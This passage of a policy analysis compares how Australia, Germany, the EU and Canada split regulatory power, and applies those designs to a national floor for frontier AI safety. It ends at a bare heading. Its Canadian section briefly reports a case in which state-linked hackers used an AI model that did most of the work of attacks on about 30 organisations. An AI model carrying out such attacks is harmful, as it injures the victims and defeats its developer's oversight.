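### Whether two training rulebooks could work

A carmaker can build one version of a car for California and another for Texas, but a developer can't split a training run between states. If California required a safety test halfway through every training run and the federal rule did not, the developer would have to run the test on the model it offers in every state or train a separate model for the other states.

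Two sets of training rules could still work if one is a stricter version of the other, because a developer can obey both by following the stricter one. They would fail if they conflicted, for example if one required a developer to keep dangerous test results for inspectors and the other required it to delete them. Congress could prevent this by granting waivers only for rules that a developer can follow without breaking the federal ones.

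The larger objection is political, because a waiver for training rules would let one state decide how developers train models for the whole country. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* opposes that kind of influence and questions whether states have the expertise for such technical work, citing the delays to Colorado's AI law. Fuel companies made a similar complaint in 2013, saying that California's electric-car rules would raise prices for buyers everywhere. The complaint is stronger for AI because carmakers could at least sell different cars in other states.

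The opt-in would also do less for AI than it does for cars. If a developer already trains every model to California's standard, people in Oregon benefit whether or not Oregon joins. Joining would mainly let Oregon enforce the standard itself. The opt-in would matter more for rules on who may use a model and for what, since a developer can apply those state by state.

Lawfare more generally questions the idea of states as laboratories, because their laws rarely resemble experiments. An experiment has a hypothesis, a plan for collecting data and an end, while most laws stay in force indefinitely. A waiver could have some of these features if Congress gave it an expiry date and required the state to publish results before renewal.

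In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) suggests an alternative that favors no state. Congress would displace state AI laws only in narrow categories where it had settled on a federal policy, and would adjust those categories over time. Bullock thinks the federal government should ideally lead on frontier development, but concedes that a polarized Congress may struggle to legislate piece by piece. A waiver has an advantage here because an agency can approve a new state rule without waiting for Congress.

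Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that replaces state law, a principle that would improve a waiver too. An AI statute could apply it by lifting its ban on state rules whenever the federal agency repeals the corresponding federal rule. A state that lost its waiver could then at least regulate where the federal government had stopped.

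## Australia's treaty-based power and its accreditation of state environmental approvals

California can set its own vehicle standards only with federal permission. Australia's states began in a stronger position because the 1901 constitution does not list the environment among federal powers. The federal Parliament still created a national environmental law, relying mainly on its powers over treaties and companies. Since 1999, that law has allowed a state's approval of a project to replace federal approval, but as of June 2026 no state had a working agreement to do this.

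### The Tasmanian Dam case

In the early 1980s, Tasmania's state-owned Hydro-Electric Commission planned a dam that would have flooded part of the Franklin River valley. Australia had joined the World Heritage Convention, a 1972 treaty that protects places of outstanding natural or cultural value, and the area went on the treaty's list in 1982. A new federal government opposed the dam, and in May 1983 Parliament passed the World Heritage Properties Conservation Act, which let the government stop work that would damage the site. Tasmania ignored the law and kept building, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *High Court of Australia case study*, so the federal government took the state to the High Court, Australia's highest court.

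Australia's constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws on "external affairs". In *Commonwealth v Tasmania* (1983), the High Court had to decide whether a treaty could make Tasmania's dam, which was entirely inside one state, an external affair. The court ruled 4 to 3 for the federal government, and Tasmania had to abandon the dam.

*External Affairs and Federalism in the Tasmanian Dam Case* (Fisher, 2012) traces the judges' split to two ways of reading the constitution. The majority followed a 1920 case in which the High Court told judges to give federal powers their ordinary meaning, without assuming that some subjects belong to the states. The minority reasoned from the federal character of the constitution as a whole. They feared that if every treaty brought new power, the federal government could take over almost any state subject by signing an agreement about it.

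Their fear had a sound legal basis, since Australian ministers can sign and ratify treaties without a vote in Parliament. Canada's Parliament, by contrast, gains no lawmaking power from a treaty.

The majority limited this power. InforMEA, a United Nations-backed website on environmental treaties, explains that a law must be "appropriate and adapted" to the treaty's purpose, though it need not carry out every obligation. Justice William Deane said that Parliament could not, for example, rely on a treaty against an obscure sheep disease to order the slaughter of every sheep in Australia when the disease had not reached the country. Deane also thought that some bans in the 1983 Act went too far, because they covered activities such as digging whether or not these would harm the site. Since the three dissenters also rejected those bans, the Court struck them down.

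The High Court took a broad view of the power in later cases, according to Environmental Law Australia. But in a 1996 case on labour treaties, the court added that a treaty must specify the general course of action it requires from governments. A promise to pursue full employment, for instance, would be too vague because it would leave governments free to adopt contradictory policies.

### Companies and referrals

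The 1983 Act also relied on Parliament's power over "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations". The Hydro-Electric Commission was a trading corporation, so Parliament could forbid it to build the dam, as the Australian Constitution Centre explains.

The scope of this power was unclear until the Work Choices case, *New South Wales v Commonwealth* (2006). Parliament had replaced most state employment law for companies with a federal system, and the states and trade unions challenged it. The High Court upheld the system by 5 to 2, holding that Parliament may regulate a company's activities, business and relationships, and the conduct of people who can affect them. The dissenters warned that this would let Parliament control many subjects the states had always run, because companies now do so much of the country's work.

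A state can also hand a subject to the federal Parliament, a step called a referral. The resulting law applies only in states that refer the subject or later adopt the law, so the constitution itself provides an opt-in. In 1990 the High Court held that the corporations power does not cover the creation of companies. The states referred that subject in 2001, which gave Australia a single national companies law.

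Referrals can also leave gaps. Every state except Western Australia has referred enough power for federal employment law to cover most unincorporated private employers. A shop assistant working for a sole trader in Perth therefore comes under state law, while one working for a company next door comes under federal law.

As in the United States, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so an Australian floor would also need a savings clause.

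### Two approvals for one project

Parliament replaced the 1983 Act with the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act). It protects nine "matters of national environmental significance", including threatened species, World Heritage sites and important wetlands. The Parliament of Australia notes that most of these matters reflect international agreements. A company planning a mine that is likely to have a significant impact on one of them needs approval from the federal environment minister, usually in addition to state approval.

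The Act allows the federal government and a state to reduce the duplication through two kinds of "bilateral agreement". Under an assessment agreement, the state studies the project's likely effects and the federal minister decides whether to approve it. Under an approval agreement, the state also decides whether to approve it. Approval agreements resemble the approved programs in US environmental law.

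Assessment agreements have had moderate success. Every state and territory had one by December 2015. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of the EPBC Act* (Samuel, 2020) reports that between July 2014 and June 2020, 25% of proposals went through these agreements and another 13% through one-off arrangements with a state. Use was limited largely because some state procedures fell below the federal standard or did not cover certain impacts. New South Wales, for example, let landowners clear some land under a code without individual assessment, so the federal government had no assessment to accredit.

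### Why approval agreements stalled

Approval agreements have been used much less, if at all. Samuel wrote that governments had never implemented one, but Power and Tomaras counted a single use in *Commonwealth Environmental Regulation*, a briefing for members of Parliament. Neither account suggests that any state had taken over federal approvals generally.

Some of the trouble was legal. If a state made even a minor change to an accredited process, the governments might have to amend their agreement or seek accreditation again, and Parliament could reject each new accreditation. The federal government also had no clear way to finish a decision that a state could not complete. A bill to fix these problems failed to pass in 2015. The government tried again in 2020 with a bill that *EPBC Act reform process underway with new Bill for approval bilateral agreements* (Pacey, 2020) describes as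 "substantially the same". That bill lapsed in the Senate in 2022.

The larger obstacle was mistrust of the states, which collect royalties from mines and may build projects themselves. Opponents doubted that a state in that position would refuse permission to protect a rare species. They had some evidence. Queensland's government sponsored the Traveston Dam, which the federal government rejected in 2009. Victoria promised to create two grassland reserves by 2020 in return for federal approval of development around Melbourne, but missed the deadline. By the time of the review, the federal government had taken no formal action over the delay.

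Companies also had reason to complain. Samuel found that large resource projects took an average of 1,009 days to assess and approve, and that much of the federal process duplicated state work. But companies were responsible for the process during about 70% of the assessment time, so removing the federal step would not have removed most of the delay.

Samuel proposed making accreditation depend on legally binding national standards that set out the environmental results a state had to achieve. States would opt in by showing that they could meet the standards, and an independent commissioner would audit both them and the federal minister. The federal law would act as a backstop for individual projects as well as for whole states. Samuel wanted the minister to be able to take over a particular decision before a state made a serious mistake. If a state approved a project in breach of its agreement,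 that project would again need federal approval, but projects that the state had properly approved would be unaffected.

### What the 2025 reforms changed

The Senate passed seven bills on November 27, 2025, after the government made a deal with the Greens, the law firm Ashurst reports. The bills adopted much of Samuel's plan but took effect gradually.

| Reform | Start date |
|---|---|
| Minister's power to make national standards | December 2, 2025 |
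| National Environmental Protection Agency | July 1, 2026 |
| First four national standards | August 21–22, 2026 |
| Remaining reforms, including new rules for approval agreements and individual projects | December 1, 2026, at the latest |

The first four standards cover nationally protected matters, environmental data, community engagement and offsets, which compensate for environmental damage. Allens' *Federal environmental reform* (2026) explains that the standards applied to new bilateral agreements from August, but to individual project approvals only once the last group of reforms began. A fifth standard, on engagement with First Nations people, was still in development.

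A state that wants to approve projects must now pass a much more detailed equivalence test. According to the Environmental Defenders Office's *Explainer on EPBC Act reforms* (2026), the minister must be satisfied that the state's process is consistent with the national standards and will not allow "unacceptable" impacts. Any significant damage that a company cannot avoid or repair must be outweighed by a "net gain" for the affected species or place. The state must also have an assessment agreement first, except for certain forestry activities.

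The minister must publish a draft agreement for comment and consider advice from the new agency's chief executive. Either house of Parliament can then block accreditation of a state's approval process. This is a considerable safeguard because Australian governments seldom have a Senate majority. In Canada, by contrast, cabinet could lower the carbon-pricing benchmark without a vote.

Once an agreement is in force, the minister can exclude particular projects from it, or suspend or cancel the whole agreement if the state breaks its terms or the standards. The agency must review each agreement within three years. The federal government also keeps the final decision on the water impacts of large coal and unconventional gas projects, whatever a state's agreement covers.

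These rules answer many of the objections that stopped the earlier bills, but they still give the minister considerable discretion. EDO points out that regulations do not have to define a "net gain", so the minister may decide what counts. Critics called the new standards "vague" and "toothless" (The Point, *'Historic' environmental standards slammed as 'vague' and 'toothless'*).

No approval agreement was in place in June 2026, although South Australia was negotiating one. In September the federal government set a new deadline for states and territories to sign up to the standards, according to The Queenslander's *Environment ministers meet to thrash out standards* (2026). Australia has one of the most carefully designed equivalence tests of any federation, but there is therefore little evidence about whether it works.

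### Which power could support a frontier AI law

The corporations power is the simplest basis for an Australian law on frontier AI. Nearly all the companies that train the leading models are trading or foreign corporations, so Parliament could require them to publish safety plans or report accidents within 72 hours. It would not have to prove that AI is a matter of national concern, as Canada's Parliament might have to.

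Australia would find the rules hard to enforce because the leading developers train their models overseas. It could bar a company from offering a model to Australian customers until the company complied, but this would work only if the company valued the Australian market more than it disliked the rules. A ban would also do little to stop people from downloading a model from abroad.

With a suitable treaty, Parliament could regulate more widely under the external affairs power, which is not limited to companies. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Australia signed in 2023, is not suitable because it is a political statement and its general promises to cooperate do not specify what Parliament should enact. Some judges have suggested that Parliament may also legislate on matters of international concern without a treaty, but the High Court has not settled the point, so drafters would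 be unwise to depend on it.

Applied to the 72-hour reporting rule, the powers compare as follows.

| Power | Whom the rule could bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Trading, financial and foreign companies | May miss individuals and some non-profit groups |
| External affairs | Anyone whose conduct the treaty covers | Needs a specific international obligation |
| Referral | Anyone covered by the referred subject | Applies only in states that agree |

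If a treaty required governments to collect reports of serious AI accidents, Parliament could probably enact the 72-hour rule for everyone. It could not use the same treaty to ban all large models, because a ban would go far beyond collecting reports. State referrals of power would be most useful for filling the gaps left by the corporations power, but they would be a poor basis for the whole scheme because any state could stay out.

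### Accrediting a state to supervise AI

Parliament could copy the EPBC Act's agreements and let an approved state supervise frontier AI developers. The drafters would have to deal with the same conflict of interest as in environmental approvals, because a state may want the jobs and data centres of a developer it supervises.

Samuel's proposal to let the minister take over individual decisions would help, because a federal regulator with that power could block one dangerous model without taking over the state's whole program. Taking over the program might require months of argument and a large new staff. But the regulator would need to act before the model is released. A mine takes years to build, so a minister has time to notice a bad approval. A developer can publish a model on the day a state clears it, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

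The agreements would also have to keep working when state law changes. Several of the environmental assessment agreements stopped working fully when states amended their planning laws. AI rules will probably change more often than planning rules, so a state should be able to make minor amendments without starting again, provided it reports them and still meets the national standard.

### Australia's AI policy

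The federal government has so far made little use of these powers for frontier AI. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models, including testing and human oversight. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose instead to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and on the regulators that enforce them. It also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise those regulators.

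The government's October 2025 guidance for organisations that use or build AI is voluntary. The plan therefore set no binding national minimum for frontier developers, which leaves the federal government without a benchmark for accrediting a state.

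## Rights to depart from central rules in Germany and the European Union

A German Land can replace parts of the federal nature conservation act by passing its own law, without federal consent, whereas an Australian state needs the federal minister's agreement before its approval of a project can replace the federal one. The European Union gives its member states similar freedom in much of environmental policy, but far less under laws that harmonize its internal market, such as the EU AI Act.

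### Germany's reform of 2006

Until 2006 the German federation could pass only framework laws on nature conservation and water, and the Länder filled in the details. The Länder governments could also veto many federal laws in the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament where they sit. The 2006 reform gave the federation full power to legislate on both subjects and reduced the Bundesrat's veto. In return, the Länder gained sole power over more subjects and a right to depart from federal law on some others (Bloise, Wenzelburger and Siewert, *To protect or not protect?*, 2022).

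Article 72(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the states depart from federal law on certain subjects. *Formelle und materielle Abweichungsrechte der Bundesländer*, by Calliess and Burchardt, lists these as hunting, nature conservation, land distribution, regional planning, water, and university admissions and degrees. When federal and state laws on one of these subjects conflict, the later one applies, so the federation can answer a departure with a new law, and the state can depart again. A new federal law normally takes effect at least six months after publication, which gives the states time to pass their departures first.

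The federal rule remains valid when a Land departs from it, and applies there again if the Land later repeals its own law, much as it would under a backstop. But nobody tests the Land's rule against a benchmark, and it may be weaker than the federal one.

The constitution bars the Länder from departing from core federal rules on nature conservation and water. According to the text reproduced by BfN, the federal nature conservation agency, no Land may depart from the general principles of nature conservation or from the law on protecting species and the marine environment. In water law, no Land may depart from rules on substances or installations, such as limits on what a chemical plant may discharge. Weak rules in one Land could easily harm another, since rivers carry pollutants downstream and many animals cross borders.

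Lawyers disagree about where the cores end. Calliess and Burchardt devote several parts of their paper to what counts as an installation or a substance, and "general principles" is vaguer still. In *Abweichungsgesetzgebung im Naturschutzrecht*, a University of Münster study, Petschulat, Weghake and colleagues (2014) concluded that the federal rules on compensating landowners were not of fundamental importance to nature conservation, and so fell outside the core, because they protect the owners rather than nature.

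### How the Länder have used the right

The federal nature conservation act gives each Land the right of first refusal when owners sell certain land in protected areas. Schleswig-Holstein and Saxony each passed a law stating that this provision does not apply there. At least one legal commentator thought that a Land could not suspend a federal rule entirely, but Petschulat and colleagues concluded that a Land may depart from a federal rule by having no rule at all.

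By July 2009 the Länder had departed from federal law only twice, both times on hunting, according to a research note for the Bundestag, the federal parliament. They used their right to depart more often after a new federal nature conservation act took effect in March 2010. Bloise and colleagues counted 241 departures from that act by January 2020. Schleswig-Holstein made 94 of them, and four Länder made none.

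Bloise and colleagues also assessed whether each departure protected nature more or less than the federal text did. Their figures add up to 111 stricter departures and 76 looser ones, and the rest were neutral or purely formal. One looser rule cut the minimum distance between construction work and a shoreline from 50 meters to 10.

| Land | Greens in government | Stricter departures | Looser departures |
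|---|---|---|---|
| Baden-Württemberg | Yes | 28 | 2 |
| Bavaria | No | 6 | 9 |
| Lower Saxony | No | 1 | 12 |
| Schleswig-Holstein, 2010–11 | No | 16 | 23 |
| Schleswig-Holstein, 2016 | Yes | 21 | 6 |

No Land loosened its rules on balance while the Green party was in government. Nature reserves and strong conservation groups also made a difference, and Berlin tightened its rules without the Greens in government. The study covers only 15 rounds of legislation and weights trivial and important changes equally, so its totals are a rough guide. Still, Schleswig-Holstein's reversal is striking because its coastline and wildlife hardly changed between 2010 and 2016.

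Letting states depart from federal rules is reasonable for local matters. Voters in Lower Saxony get the shoreline rules they elected a government to write, and they live with most of the results. The effects of lax rules for a frontier AI developer would spread beyond the state that wrote them.

There is no reliable count of departures for the other subjects. In 2018 the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, asked the Land parliaments how often they had used the right and learned that their databases did not systematically record it. The service could offer only examples, such as water laws in Bavaria and Saarland. Scholars also disagree about whether the constitution requires a Land to label a departure as one. Any AI law that allows departures should require states to enter them in a public register, because otherwise developers will struggle to find out which rule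 applies.

The federal government can't veto a departure. If it believes a Land has legislated within an exempt core, it can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down the law.

### When the federation itself may legislate

Under Article 72(2), the federation may legislate on certain subjects only where a national law is necessary to establish equal living conditions across the country, or to maintain legal or economic unity in the national interest. This test has not applied to nature conservation or water since 2006.

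For decades the test had little effect. Rau writes in *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism* that the Constitutional Court treated necessity as a political question and never struck down a federal law for failing an earlier version of the test. Parliament tightened the wording in 1994 and gave the Länder a special procedure for challenging federal laws on this ground.

Bavaria soon challenged a federal law that set national standards for training geriatric nurses. In its 2002 ruling, the Constitutional Court held that it would strictly review whether federal laws were necessary, including the facts parliament had relied on, but would leave parliament some latitude in its predictions. It upheld most of the law as necessary for economic unity. Rau welcomed the stricter review but doubted that the Court had made the test precise, because it had replaced vague terms with other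 vague terms, such as "considerable disadvantages for the entire economy".

In 2015, the Federal Constitutional Court applied the test and unanimously struck down a monthly allowance of €150 for parents who did not use public daycare. The Court's *No federal legislative competence for child care allowance* (2015) explains that equal living conditions can justify a federal law only if conditions in the Länder have diverged so drastically that they endanger the country's social structure, or are clearly about to. A general wish to improve people's lives is not enough. The allowance also could not create legal unity, because it let Länder such as Bavaria keep paying similar benefits of their own.

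A German floor on frontier AI would probably rest on the federation's power over economic affairs, which is still subject to the necessity test. The federation would struggle to justify the floor as a way to make the law uniform, because the Länder could add stricter rules. In Canada, by contrast, the room left for provincial rules helped the carbon-pricing Act survive.

The federation would have to argue that differing Land rules, or none, would seriously damage the national economy. It could point to cyberattacks that spread from one Land to the rest of the country. The wording before the 1994 revision would have suited this argument better because it expressly allowed federal laws where one Land's rules might harm the interests of other Länder, a ground the revision removed.

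### The Union's two routes to stricter rules

The European Union is a union of sovereign states rather than a federal state. Its members created it by treaty and may leave it, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, and it has only the powers that the treaties give it. But valid EU law prevails over national law, so a member state that wants stricter protection has much the same problem as a Land.

A member state's right to depart from an EU law depends on which article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) the law is based on. Article 193 makes laws adopted under the treaty's main environmental power minimum standards. A member state may keep or introduce stricter protection as long as it respects the rest of the treaties. It must notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, but does not need permission. In 2005, the EU's Court of Justice let Germany apply tighter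 limits on landfill waste than the EU directive required.

Article 114 supports laws that remove differences between national rules so that goods and services can move freely. Departures would undo some of that work, so the treaty makes them difficult. Under Article 114(4), a state may keep a stricter rule it already had if it can justify the rule by a major need such as public security, health or the environment. To introduce a new one, it must satisfy Article 114(5), which requires:

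- new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment;
- a problem specific to that state;
- a problem that arose after the Union adopted its law.

In either case the state must notify the Commission, which also checks under Article 114(6) that the rule is not arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. The Commission has six months to decide and can take up to six more months if the matter is complex and poses no danger to human health. If it misses the deadline, the state may apply the rule.

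### Upper Austria's ban on modified crops

Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine Länder, wanted to ban genetically modified crops to protect its many small and organic farms. A 2001 EU directive already governed the release of genetically modified organisms. Austria could not rely on Article 193 because the Union had adopted the directive under its internal market power. In March 2003 Austria instead notified the Commission of the draft ban under what is now Article 114(5).

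Austria's evidence was a 2002 study on how to keep farming areas free of genetically modified crops. The Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority, which found nothing in the study that would justify a ban. Although the study was new, much of the research behind it was older than the directive, so Austria failed to show new scientific evidence.

It also failed to show a specific problem. The agency found no evidence that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems that needed a separate risk assessment, and small farms are common across Europe. The Commission rejected the ban in September 2003.

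Upper Austria and the Austrian government lost in the Union's lower court in 2005 and in the Court of Justice in 2007. A state has to meet all the conditions, so either failure would have been enough to defeat the case. Austria also invoked the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before the science is certain, but the lower court held that the principle could not help a state that had not met the article's conditions.

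A state does not have to prove that its problem is unique, but a problem that affects every member state in the same way will not qualify. The Netherlands wanted to limit soot from new diesel cars earlier than the rest of the Union, and the Commission refused. The Court of Justice annulled that refusal in 2008 because the Commission had not properly considered Dutch air-quality data.

Austria eventually got its way through politics when the Union amended the directive in 2015 to let member states ban the growing of genetically modified crops for reasons such as farm policy or land use. Austria used the new right that year.

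### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, mainly under Article 114. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSIS notes that the Union can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

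Only the Commission may enforce these duties, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most products that companies build with the models, such as software that screens job applicants. If a national authority suspects that a model breaks the rules, it can ask the Commission to act.

The duties for new models began in August 2025. Most of the leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. The Commission may demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to meet the duties for models released before August 2025.

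The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models. It also asked for sole authority over most products that a company builds on its own model, which would move more supervision from national authorities to the Commission.

### What member states may still do

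The Act expressly allows some departures. A member state may pass laws that protect workers better, and it may set stricter limits on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by the police. The Act also leaves national security and military uses of AI to the member states.

Suppose a member state wanted a stricter rule for frontier developers, requiring them to report every serious AI accident to its own government within 72 hours. The code of practice sets deadlines according to the severity of the incident, and some are longer than 72 hours. The state had no such law before 2024, so it could not use Article 114(4) and would need approval under Article 114(5).

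A state seeking a new frontier AI rule would have no trouble finding new evidence, because models have become far more capable since 2024. But the evidence would mostly concern cyberattacks and weapons, and Article 114(5) mentions only the environment and the working environment. The state would also have to show that the problem was specific to it. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, could argue that it is unusually exposed to cyberattacks, but most countries could not make even that argument. A new frontier rule is therefore very unlikely to win approval, and a state that thinks the Union's rules are too weak would do better to seek an amendment, as Austria did.

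### An exempt core for catastrophic risk

A federation could apply the German design to AI by letting states depart from national rules, except for a core of rules on catastrophic risk. States could then write their own rules on AI in schools, hiring or policing, where most of the effects are local. The EU's AI Act already leaves member states some choice over worker protection and facial recognition.

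A core has one clear advantage over Canada's design, which is that no official decides whether a state's safety rules are good enough, so states have no equivalence test to bargain over. The German figures also suggest a real risk of weaker rules. About four in ten of the departures that changed the level of protection lowered it, even though those Länder had no frontier developer to please.

However, an exempt core stops states from adopting stricter rules as well as weaker ones. Buzbee's objection to ceilings applies here too, because no state could make up for a lenient national regulator.

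A better version would forbid states from setting weaker rules anywhere in the core but let them set stricter ones for duties that a developer can perform state by state, such as filing incident reports or hiring an auditor. Only the national government would set rules on how to train a model or when to halt one, because a developer can't vary those by state.

The drafters would also need to define the core in concrete terms. If they reserved "catastrophic risk" for the national government, a developer could argue that almost any state rule on cybersecurity belonged in the core, and courts would face the same difficulty as with Germany's "general principles". A list of duties for models above a stated amount of training compute would be easier to apply, though the legislature would have to update it as smaller models became more capable.

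## Could Canada's Parliament set a floor for frontier AI?

No court has ruled on whether Canada's Parliament has the constitutional power to set a national floor for frontier AI. Its only attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died in January 2025 before anyone could challenge it in court.

### The bill that died in 2025

The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on June 16, 2022, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed privacy law. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and the industry minister could have ordered a company to stop using one. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, points out that the government had not consulted the public on AIDA and that the bill left cabinet to define "high-impact". The industry minister, who would have enforced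 the law, was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

Under pressure from a parliamentary committee, the minister proposed a list of high-impact systems in 2023, along with duties for general-purpose AI. AIDA would then have covered frontier models, but also software that screens job applicants and systems that moderate online content. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, complained in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024) that a system could be on the list without posing any risk of harm. He also objected that one department would both write and enforce the rules, with no right of appeal. Fines could have reached $25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

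Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, supported the bill and told the committee in February 2024 that Canada urgently needed a law of this kind. But the Assembly of First Nations and several civil society groups warned of lawsuits over the lack of consultation, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*. The committee stopped its detailed review in May 2024, and the AI Safety Gov Tracker records that the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on January 6, 2025.

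Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, explained in the magazine Policy Options that AIDA's drafters relied mainly on Parliament's powers over trade and criminal law, not on the national concern doctrine. He thought those powers made the bill valid, but he rejected national concern as a basis for regulating AI. His reasons for doing so are a good starting point for testing a narrower law.

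### Canadian policy in late 2026

Canada still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026). Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that federal regulators apply existing laws on privacy, human rights, competition and consumer protection to AI. They also have a voluntary code for generative AI and a binding directive on automated decisions, but the directive covers only the federal government's own systems.

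Canada's June 2026 AI strategy focused on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI, and lacked detail on safety, as Ha (2026) reported in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. It gave $50 million, though, to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models.

The bills before Parliament deal with other problems. Bill C-34 would require companies that run AI chatbots to act responsibly and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The government has also proposed a Digital Safety Commission to oversee privacy and social media. It could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, BetaKit reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026).

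On frontier AI, the government has mostly sought international cooperation. AI minister Evan Solomon called the possibility of a model going "rogue" a real concern (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). He and Prime Minister Mark Carney want an international Technology Stability Board, where countries would cooperate on testing models, releasing them and reporting incidents. In early December, Solomon said countries needed to set up such a body very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

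Provinces have regulated particular uses of AI. Quebec's privacy law requires organizations to tell people when software alone has made a decision about them, and Ontario passed a law in 2024 on how public bodies use AI. But no province appears to have a law on frontier developers. If Parliament created a backstop today, the federal rule would therefore apply in every province at first. The provinces would have no existing systems to defend, whereas Quebec and Alberta did when the carbon price began.

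### A subject narrower than AI

Suppose Parliament created a backstop with minimum safety standards for companies that train or release frontier models. A company would have to test its models for catastrophic risks, protect them from theft and report serious accidents within 72 hours.

To use the national concern doctrine, the federal government would first have to define a subject distinct from provincial matters. Pelletier argued that AI mixes federal and provincial matters and lacks the "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that the Supreme Court requires. He was right about AI as a whole. Software that screens job applicants belongs mostly to employment law, and software that reads X-rays belongs partly to health care. A permanent federal power over "AI" would reach into nearly everything a province does, much as a power over "inflation" would have in 1976.

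Frontier safety is a much narrower subject. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would limit it to a few companies, and the standards would concern only catastrophic risks. People use frontier models for many purposes, but that does not defeat this argument. Radioactive materials also have many uses, and a federal regulator licenses them even in hospitals, which the provinces otherwise run.

The threshold could become a problem later, because smaller models are becoming more capable. If cabinet could lower it by regulation until the law covered universities and ordinary software companies, a court might conclude that the law's real subject was AI in general. Parliament could reduce this danger by requiring evidence that a class of models poses a catastrophic risk before cabinet may extend the law to that class.

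International agreements would help less than they did in the carbon case, because no treaty comparable to the Paris Agreement covers frontier AI. Canada joined an AI safety declaration in November, but as the title of Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests, it is not clear what it can achieve. Carney's proposed board might not change this, because the charter of its model, the Financial Stability Board, creates no legal obligations.

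### What one lax province could do

The federal government would also have to show that leaving out one province would jeopardize the scheme in the others. Pelletier doubted that it could show this for AI.

Suppose Ontario and Quebec required developers to test models before release and Alberta did not. A company could train its model in Alberta and release it online. Ontario could ban its hospitals and businesses from using the model, but it could not stop someone in Calgary from using it to attack a hospital in Toronto.

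Ontario could not simply extend its law to Alberta. In *Interprovincial Co-operatives v The Queen* (1976), Manitoba tried to make chemical plants in Ontario and Saskatchewan pay for mercury that flowed downstream and damaged its fisheries. The Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that Manitoba could not do this to companies operating with permission from their own provinces. A province threatened by a dangerous AI model from another province would have much the same problem.

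Alberta also has a reason to be lenient, because it is competing for data centres. In December 2024, it said it wanted to attract $100 billion of investment in them within five years. The federal government has a similar conflict of interest. Chambers reports that in January 2026 the government invited companies to propose data centres of at least 100 megawatts.

The argument is stronger for some duties than for others. If Alberta did not require a company to report the theft of a model, other provinces might not know that criminals had it. By contrast, Ontario alone could require every company that offers a model there to publish a safety plan, which everyone in Canada could then read. A court should be more willing to accept that provinces cannot manage testing, security and the power to stop a release, where one province with weak rules can undo what the others have done.

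Companies' complaints about following ten sets of rules would add little to the case for Parliament setting a floor. Bankes and colleagues note that in 1921 the Privy Council refused to accept a desire for uniform national policy as a basis for federal power.

### Evidence of grave harm

Nobody disputed the threat of climate change in the carbon case, but a province challenging an AI law might dispute the threat from frontier AI. The federal government would therefore need stronger evidence of that threat than it has published so far.

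Official assessments of cyberattacks would provide some of it. Canada's cyber security agency judged in its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026* that AI was almost certainly making attacks easier to carry out and improving their quality and scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations in several countries, and that the model did most of the work itself. The developer, the attackers and many of the victims were in different countries, so a provincial border would offer little protection.

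The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is evidence of a serious possibility but does not show how often a novice would succeed outside a test.

The federal government would not need to estimate the probability of human extinction to set a floor. Under the 2021 ruling, a serious risk of future harm to life or health is enough, and one successful attack on a power grid or hospital network could meet that standard. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has criticized people who put a number on extinction risk, and he has a point when he calls such estimates a "gut vibe check" (The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around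 the world*, 2026).

Frontier AI fits the doctrine better than carbon does in one respect, because a single stolen or badly tested model could do great damage, as a nuclear accident could.

The government's record would make its case harder to argue in court. When asked in September whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon replied only that the government takes "all the risks seriously". A province could also argue that a government that gave frontier safety little space in its national strategy did not regard it as an urgent national concern. The government's best answer would be a published risk assessment from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, written before the bill.

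### The effect on provincial power

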